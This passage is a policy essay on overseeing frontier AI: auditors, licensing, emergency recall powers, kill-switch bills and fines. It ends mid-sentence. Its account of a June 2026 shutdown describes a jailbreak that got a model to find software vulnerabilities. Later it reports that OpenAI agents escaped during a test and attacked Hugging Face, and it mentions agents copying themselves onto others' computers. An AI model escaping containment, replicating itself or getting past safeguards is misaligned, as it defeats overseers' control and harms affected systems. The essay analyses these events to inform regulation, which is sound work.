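Cybersecurity has long relied on private assessors. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. The largest merchants have a yearly assessment, usually by an approved firm that they choose and pay, while smaller ones mostly fill in a questionnaire. Software companies often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls. One type of report covers how the controls were designed on a given date, and another tests whether they worked over several months.

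Some certified companies still suffered large breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, had passed its assessments before hackers stole about 130 million card numbers in 2008. Target's assessor certified it in September 2013, and two months later hackers got into its tills and stole 40 million card numbers.

Defenders of the card standard reply that these companies had stopped complying by the time of the breach. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells assessments, said for years that it had never investigated a card breach at a company that was fully compliant at the time. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because it contains hundreds of requirements, and investigators who know how the hackers got in can nearly always find one that the company had failed to meet. To measure how much compliance helps, researchers would have to inspect similar companies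 that hackers had not breached just as closely.

The best comparison comes from American hospitals that formally declared they had met federal standards for electronic records, which included a security review. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found that these hospitals at first had fewer breaches by outsiders than similar hospitals, but the improvement did not continue into the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell, while malicious breaches by staff showed no link to the declarations. The hospitals certified themselves, with a risk of government audits, so an outside assessor might have had more effect.

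Certification can even attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Sites with a competing seal that had stricter requirements were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times.

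The British government reports a more favourable figure, saying that organisations with its basic Cyber Essentials certificate make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Part of that difference probably arises because organisations that seek a certificate are already more careful. SOC 2 is harder to judge because companies usually show the reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

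This evidence only weakly supports relying on annual AI audits. Checking basic precautions probably helps, especially at companies that had neglected those precautions, but the benefit can fade, and a certificate granted too easily may be worse than none. A mandatory audit like Illinois's at least avoids TRUSTe's selection problem, because large developers can't opt out. Developers will also have to publish redacted copies of the reports, so researchers should learn more about these audits than they have about SOC 2 audits.

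### Who chooses, who pays and who can be sued

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. California has a similar rule on payment. Neither state stops a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it dislikes. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs" (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

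An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, found that under this system auditors reported only 7 percent of plants over the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

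The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether choice, payment or rechecking mattered most. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a second tester can measure smoke from the same chimney but may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than anyone has for the Illinois arrangement. California's panel recommended licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's accounting fraud.

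Auditors might also be more careful if victims could sue them, as banks have tried to do in cybersecurity. After a 2005 breach at CardSystems, a payment processor, Merrick Bank sued Savvis, which had certified the processor's security. In 2014 other banks sued Target's assessor, Trustwave, but quickly dropped the case. American courts have been wary of negligence claims against auditors by people who did not hire them since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York ruling in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that liability would have no limit.

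The Illinois act creates no private right to sue, according to LegiScan, so a victim would need another legal basis for a claim against a developer or its auditor. If auditors were fully liable for a catastrophe, probably nobody would be willing to do audits. For an auditor who charged $1 million and faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion, the expected loss would equal the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who follow best practices without removing liability altogether, so an auditor who signed a report without doing the tests could still lose a lawsuit.

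### A market in private regulators

The law professor Gillian Hadfield, a member of California's panel, proposes a more ambitious form of private oversight called a "regulatory market". The government would decide what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would choose the tests and rules, compete on cost and quality, and lose their licences if they failed to achieve the required result. Supporters hope that a private regulator could pay for scarce engineers and change its tests within weeks, while an agency might need years to change a rule.

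SB 813 contains parts of this idea. Its first version, in 2025, would have given developers with a certificate from such a body a defence against some injury lawsuits. A later version would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law has neither provision. It also doesn't require developers to hire a regulator, and without that requirement there may not be much of a market. The panel's proposals for licences, baseline standards and mandatory testing would bring California considerably closer to Hadfield's model.

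A regulatory market works best when the government can measure results. A licensing agency could compare two regulators of delivery vans by counting crashes, but it would learn little about which of two AI regulators is better if no developer under either had caused a catastrophe. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. The market would also be tiny. If four regulators shared twelve developers equally, each would have three clients, and losing one would cost it a third of its business. Assigning developers to regulators would remove the pressure to keep clients, but also much of the competition that Hadfield's model relies on.

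Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a confidential government registry that would partly address the shortage of public expertise. Developers would disclose each advanced model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard to register. Officials could see what every leading company was building and gradually learn enough to supervise that work themselves or to oversee private bodies that did.

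### An AI version of FINRA

In 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an AI version of FINRA, a private organisation funded largely by the stockbroking firms it regulates. FINRA writes rules, inspects brokers, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The AI version would be a single industry body instead of several competing ones. It could hire people who understand frontier models and set one standard for all of them, which would leave companies less room to shop around for lenient auditors.

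Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA depends on securities law and a federal agency, and it does. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can inspect FINRA itself. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that even with this oversight, 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. The count was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' records, and no one can yet make a similar count for AI developers.

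The nuclear industry is a better example for Hassabis. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry. AI companies face a similar risk. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with real improvements in safety. But its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute did not press the owner's board hard enough to force out the company's top executives until after that order.

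The White House Accord currently has the industry half of this arrangement. Its signatories will meet regularly to set standards, but no agency has to approve the standards, and nobody can fine or expel a company that ignores them. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. Congress could address both problems by requiring frontier developers to join a standards body and putting a public agency in charge of it. FINRA's predecessor began in much the same way, under a 1938 law that let brokers regulate themselves while the SEC, then four years old, supervised them.

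## Stopping a model: approval before release, emergency orders and recalls

If an auditor or a government tester finds that a model is dangerous, somebody still needs the legal power to stop it. Drug and aircraft laws bar companies from selling a product until an agency approves it. Most privacy and security law lets companies launch products without approval, and the regulator steps in after something has gone wrong.

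### What each kind of mistake costs

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law, and a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

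Keeping good products off the market also harms people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year to 16 after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, partly because the fall began before the law passed. Regulators may also be too cautious because the victims of a bad drug can name the official who approved it, while patients who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market usually never find out.

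Approval can also fail to stop a dangerous product. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. One of the planes crashed in October 2018. The FAA then estimated in an internal analysis that about 15 more would crash over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the planes keep flying. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the EU had done so. An agency that approves products in advance still needs an emergency power and has to be willing to use it.

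Privacy regulators have already stopped one AI product. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose, so the ban did little harm to output partly because people evaded it.

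How sure a regulator should be before stopping a model depends on how long the model will be unavailable. Suppose that delaying a safe model by three months costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing a dangerous one does $100 billion of damage, which the delay would give the company time to prevent. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, then:

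- releasing it costs *p* × $100 billion on average;
- delaying it costs (1 − *p*) × $2 billion on average.

Delay is the better choice once *p* exceeds 2/102, or about 2 percent. If the delay lasted two years and cost $16 billion, *p* would have to exceed 16/116, or about 14 percent. A regulator can reasonably order a short stop on thin evidence, but should need much more evidence for a long one.

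Another difference between AI and drugs is that a developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it keeps the model on its own servers, while a bad drug sits in thousands of medicine cabinets. This weakens the case for requiring approval for every release. But nobody can recall published weights, and officials may be too slow to stop an attack that spreads by itself. Requiring approval is therefore easiest to justify before a company publishes a very capable model's weights or uses such a model to help build its successor.

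### Eighteen days in June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government no new power to stop a model. It set up only the voluntary review of up to 30 days, based on classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Mondaq notes. Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the review, according to AI Central's *Reauthorized*, so neither was ready when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

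Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and a less restricted related model, Mythos 5, but he refused.

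On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers, as *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day.

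The government cited national security and the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that models already on the market carried the same risk. Two days before the order, Amodei had published the essay asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. The company still supported such a power, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

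White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. According to AI Central, Anthropic showed over the next two weeks that the same jailbreak worked about as well on Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also replaced Amodei as lead negotiator with another co-founder, Tom Brown, and the talks reportedly became more technical.

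On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

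Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had not planned to do this but agreed. This was formally a request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

The June order poorly matched the danger officials described. American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, but the order covered only foreigners, probably because export control was the quickest power available. The evidence also came from a company that makes competing models, so officials should have had someone else reproduce it and try the jailbreak on other models before they acted.

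In the government's defence, it acted three days after the release, when it may not have known that other models had the same weakness, and Anthropic did strengthen its safeguards. But the shutdown lasted 18 days, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued over what it called "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Hendrix points out that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the shutdown took a defensive tool away from them.

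### Fast power without public reasons

Critics on the left and right made similar complaints. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the government's approach as "No law. No process. No oversight." Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the supposedly voluntary vetting was "not voluntary at all" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He worried that companies out of political favour would have to pull products on a Friday afternoon to satisfy particular officials. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

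Some observers had reasons to suspect a political motive. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and according to AI Central, a federal judge had already ruled that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to punish it. This does not prove that the June order was political, but the government did not publish a detailed finding, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a sincere mistake or the result of a grudge. If the government had good reasons, publishing them would have helped it too.

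The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 helps explain the secrecy, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. That exemption makes some sense for missile parts, where an agency may have to act on intelligence it can't disclose, but less for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users. Four House members from both parties had to write to Lutnick to ask for the order's legal basis.

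By the end of July, the White House had sent leading developers draft standards for the voluntary review but had not published them, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress and the public therefore could not see what the government might expect of these companies.

### Three bills that would let the government block a model

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing frontier models in 2023, before governments lost interest and settled on published safety frameworks. The events of June and July 2026 revived the proposal. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors one of the new bills, blames a "collective action problem" for the weakness of voluntary promises.

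*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency terms in the table come from the version introduced in July, which Trahan has been revising.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
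| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What standard | No binding federal safety standard; verifiers judge whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The conditions for federal approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who may block | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government, by withholding approval | Secretary of Commerce |
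| On what finding | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | None needed, because release requires approval | An unacceptably dangerous model; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate danger |
| What appeal | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | Ordinary court challenge to an agency decision | Sponsors promise "due process"; ordinary court challenge |

Federal law normally lets a company challenge an agency's decision in court even when a statute doesn't mention appeals. Those cases can take a year or more, which could be most of a model's commercial life. A special fast appeal therefore matters more to an AI developer than to a drug company.

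The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the agency approved it, as Congress did with drugs in 1962, so a shortage of testers would delay everyone. Discussing another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the government's capacity to test. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach.

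The number of testers needed would depend heavily on what counts as a new model. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 16 new models a year near the frontier. If each review took one team six weeks, two teams could handle them. But if every model also had ten updates large enough to need review, the agency would have 160 more reviews and need about 20 teams in total. Legislators would have to exempt minor updates without letting companies pass off a new model as a minor update.

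The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would use a permissive test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) counts risk mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion, so the model would pass easily. If 16 such models were released every year, the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be about 1.6 percent, and many of the victims would have gained little from the models.

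The revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for using AI systems to develop their own successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The stricter SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of such development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's November outline includes a milder measure, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

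Probably none of the three bills would have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but one of the models involved was an internal prototype. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Evaluators inside the company might at least have noticed the escape sooner. Testing a model's hacking skills can itself be dangerous, so a law on approvals also needs rules for containing models during tests.

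Other members of Congress would go further. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticises a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. The magazine says the department could even nationalise a model it judged too dangerous, and that this would discourage companies from building the best models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Jayapal's framework would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress to operate, and to renew it every ten years. Votes in Congress on individual companies would be more public than June's negotiations but at least as political.

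Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A licensing law would probably need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### A duty to keep an off switch

An order to stop a model works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill-switch bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John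 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), though senators expected none of the pending AI bills to advance.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a similar one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and counts an incident only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Unless "system" means a whole product line, the bill would miss newly released models, which have no earnings yet, in the months when people know least about them.

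June's shutdown also suggests that the law should require developers to be able to disable a single capability, or cut off a single customer or country, without shutting down the whole model. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everyone but could not exclude a particular group of users, so an order aimed at foreigners stopped American hospitals and banks from using it too. More selective orders would be less disruptive, and officials might then be more willing to issue them when they should.

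No such duty can help once a model's weights are public or stolen. A developer also can't switch off a copy that an agent has made on somebody else's computer, although it could perhaps help the computer's owner find the copy.

### The European power to withdraw a model

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there binding.

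The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, the line on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so the Commission could request either by meeting only the article's general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

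The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can act first in an urgent case. The developer can challenge the decision in EU courts. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction. The article concerns the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from European customers and keep using it in its own laboratory in California.

### What a lawful emergency order needs

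American courts sometimes let an agency act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The law gave inspectors a defined standard and required an answer within five days when a mine owner asked for temporary relief. An AI statute could similarly define a trigger, require evidence, set a time limit and provide for quick review.

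**Trigger.** The statute has to describe the danger precisely enough for a judge to tell whether it exists. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a present or impending catastrophic risk from listed kinds of event, with much the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the state laws. Help with weapons or hacking counts only if it isn't publicly available elsewhere. If Anthropic could show that the June jailbreak worked equally well on other companies' models, the government would therefore have had a weak case for a long order. But this condition could also let a company defend a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, when an agency should be able to act against both.

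**Evidence.** Officials need evidence from a source other than the company and its competitors. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need to retain a verifier. For smaller companies, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers or government testers. An emergency power is of little use until officials know which company to order, and in July five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's admission that its agent was responsible.

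**Time limit.** The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after the company has had a chance to fix the problem. This order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A longer stop therefore requires more evidence, as the earlier calculation suggests it should. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. June's 18-day shutdown was shorter than the 45-day limit on a provisional order, so the bill would not necessarily have prevented it. But the government would have had to give its reasons and tell Anthropic at the start what it had to do.

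**Review.** At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the company would not have to prove its model safe. This matters because nobody can prove a frontier model safe, as the demand for a guarantee in June showed. Trahan's summary describes the hearing as "expedited" but gives no deadline. A hearing in the sixth week of a 45-day order would be nearly worthless, so a deadline of five or ten days would be much better. Judges could examine secret evidence privately, as they already do in other national-security cases. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

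The law would also have to prevent officials from bypassing the procedure. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way the federal government can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department's order in June relied on export controls and national security. A future Secretary could use the same argument to avoid the written finding, the time limit and the hearing, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against models already on public sale.

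## Enforcing the law: staff, penalties, liability and the split between states and nations

An agency that issues emergency orders, reads incident reports or takes developers to court needs staff who understand frontier models, but few governments have hired many.

### Staff and budgets

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. A month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Indian Express gave a figure of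 about 40 in September.

Forty people would be about three for each of a dozen frontier developers, and they have to read risk reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases that will survive in court. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act then gave the office more to supervise, including AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

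The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission on 1 June for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers too, which cost much less than inspectors.

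The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Its parent institute received $1.85 billion (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). A House bill would double the centre's budget to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

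Britain spends far more than the United States. Its science department, DSIT, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025–26. By the end of that year the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's annual report (DSIT (2026)). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it closer to a sixth, because it includes a temporary loan that brings the centre's funds to about $15 million this year.

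The British institute has more technical staff than the EU's safety unit but, unlike that unit, has no power to make a company cooperate. The American centre is short of both staff and power.

More money wouldn't solve all of the American centre's problems. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. According to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer found that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before June's shutdown, but that the results had little influence on the decision. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more funding. Those ties could also make its findings less believable when a company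 has friends or enemies in the White House.

California gave the job of enforcing SB 53 to existing offices, including the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. When Californians created a privacy agency by ballot measure in 2020, they guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. SB 53 has no similar guarantee, so these offices have to compete for enforcement money every year.

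*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites the $2.1 billion a year that the FDA, a mature regulator, spends overseeing drugs, which is 210 times the American centre's regular budget. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the FDA oversees many more companies and products. But a single frontier model can require specialists in hacking, biology and machine learning, whom AI companies pay very well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit them and suggested "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government temporarily. This is probably realistic, though an official who expects to return to an AI company may hesitate to antagonise it.

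### Fines in hours and days of sales

Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can owe up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. The 7 percent that The Indian Express mentions applies to banned uses of AI, not to these duties. The American states chose fixed sums. Suppose a developer has €20 billion in yearly revenue, or about €2.3 million an hour:

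| Law | Maximum penalty | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, here €600 million | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Less than half an hour |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Less than half an hour, then a little over an hour |

Illinois also relies on its attorney general to enforce its act.

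If the developer in the table could gain €100 million by skipping a safety test, a €600 million fine would deter it as long as it expected at least a one in six chance of paying. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. The state laws could still get companies to publish frameworks and file reports, because doing so costs little. They are much less likely to stop a company from releasing a valuable model when its own framework says it should wait.

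European law has a different weakness, which affects small companies. The €15 million limit is the higher of the two for any company with less than €500 million in turnover, so a start-up with €50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would probably fine it much less.

Losing sales may deter a large developer more than a fine would. If a regulator took all of this company's products off the market for 18 days, the length of June's shutdown, the company would lose almost €1 billion in sales, well above the maximum European fine. June's order affected only two of Anthropic's models, and lost sales are not the same as lost profit, but the power to restrict a model is clearly part of the deterrent. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would add a fine of $20 million a day, about a third of this company's daily sales.

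Regulators can also take away what a company gained by breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos, because it had misled customers about how it used them. For a frontier developer, losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would hurt much more than a state penalty. Deletion would be a harsh response to a late report, so courts would probably accept it only for serious violations.

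Executives may also worry about being prosecuted themselves. Uber's former security chief was convicted for his part in hiding a breach, and a conviction, unlike a fine, can't be paid by the company. Bad publicity is a less certain deterrent, since Home Depot's customers seem to have kept shopping there after its breach.

### What happened to large privacy fines

Since 2018 the GDPR has allowed fines of up to 4 percent of annual turnover, so it is the best available test of large percentage fines. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. The fine was about 1 percent of Meta's annual turnover. The dispute had begun ten years earlier, under the previous law, with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

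The Irish regulator had not wanted to fine Meta in that case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. Other national authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, ordered the fine.

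Something similar had happened a few months earlier. Schrems's organisation, noyb, complained about Facebook's use of personal data for advertising on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland first proposed a fine of €28–36 million. After the board intervened, the fine rose to €210 million, more than four and a half years after the complaint. Cases continue after a fine is set, because companies usually appeal and the Irish regulator can't collect the money until a court confirms the fine.

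One explanation is that Ireland had too few staff for the companies it supervised. Critics also suspected that it didn't want to upset important employers. The Irish regulator replied that complex cases need careful work to survive an appeal. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the regulator's proposed fines were so much lower than the final ones. In 2025 the EU passed a law that will generally require authorities to finish cross-border investigations within 15 months, with up to another year for complex ones. It applies from April 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR did.

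For frontier models, the AI Act avoids the GDPR's one-stop shop by having the Commission supervise them itself, so no developer can choose a lenient regulator by moving its European headquarters. But if the Commission is too cautious about enforcement, nobody can overrule it as the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland's regulator.

American privacy enforcement had a different problem. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It gets an order that tells the company to behave, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Several large companies did, or allegedly did:

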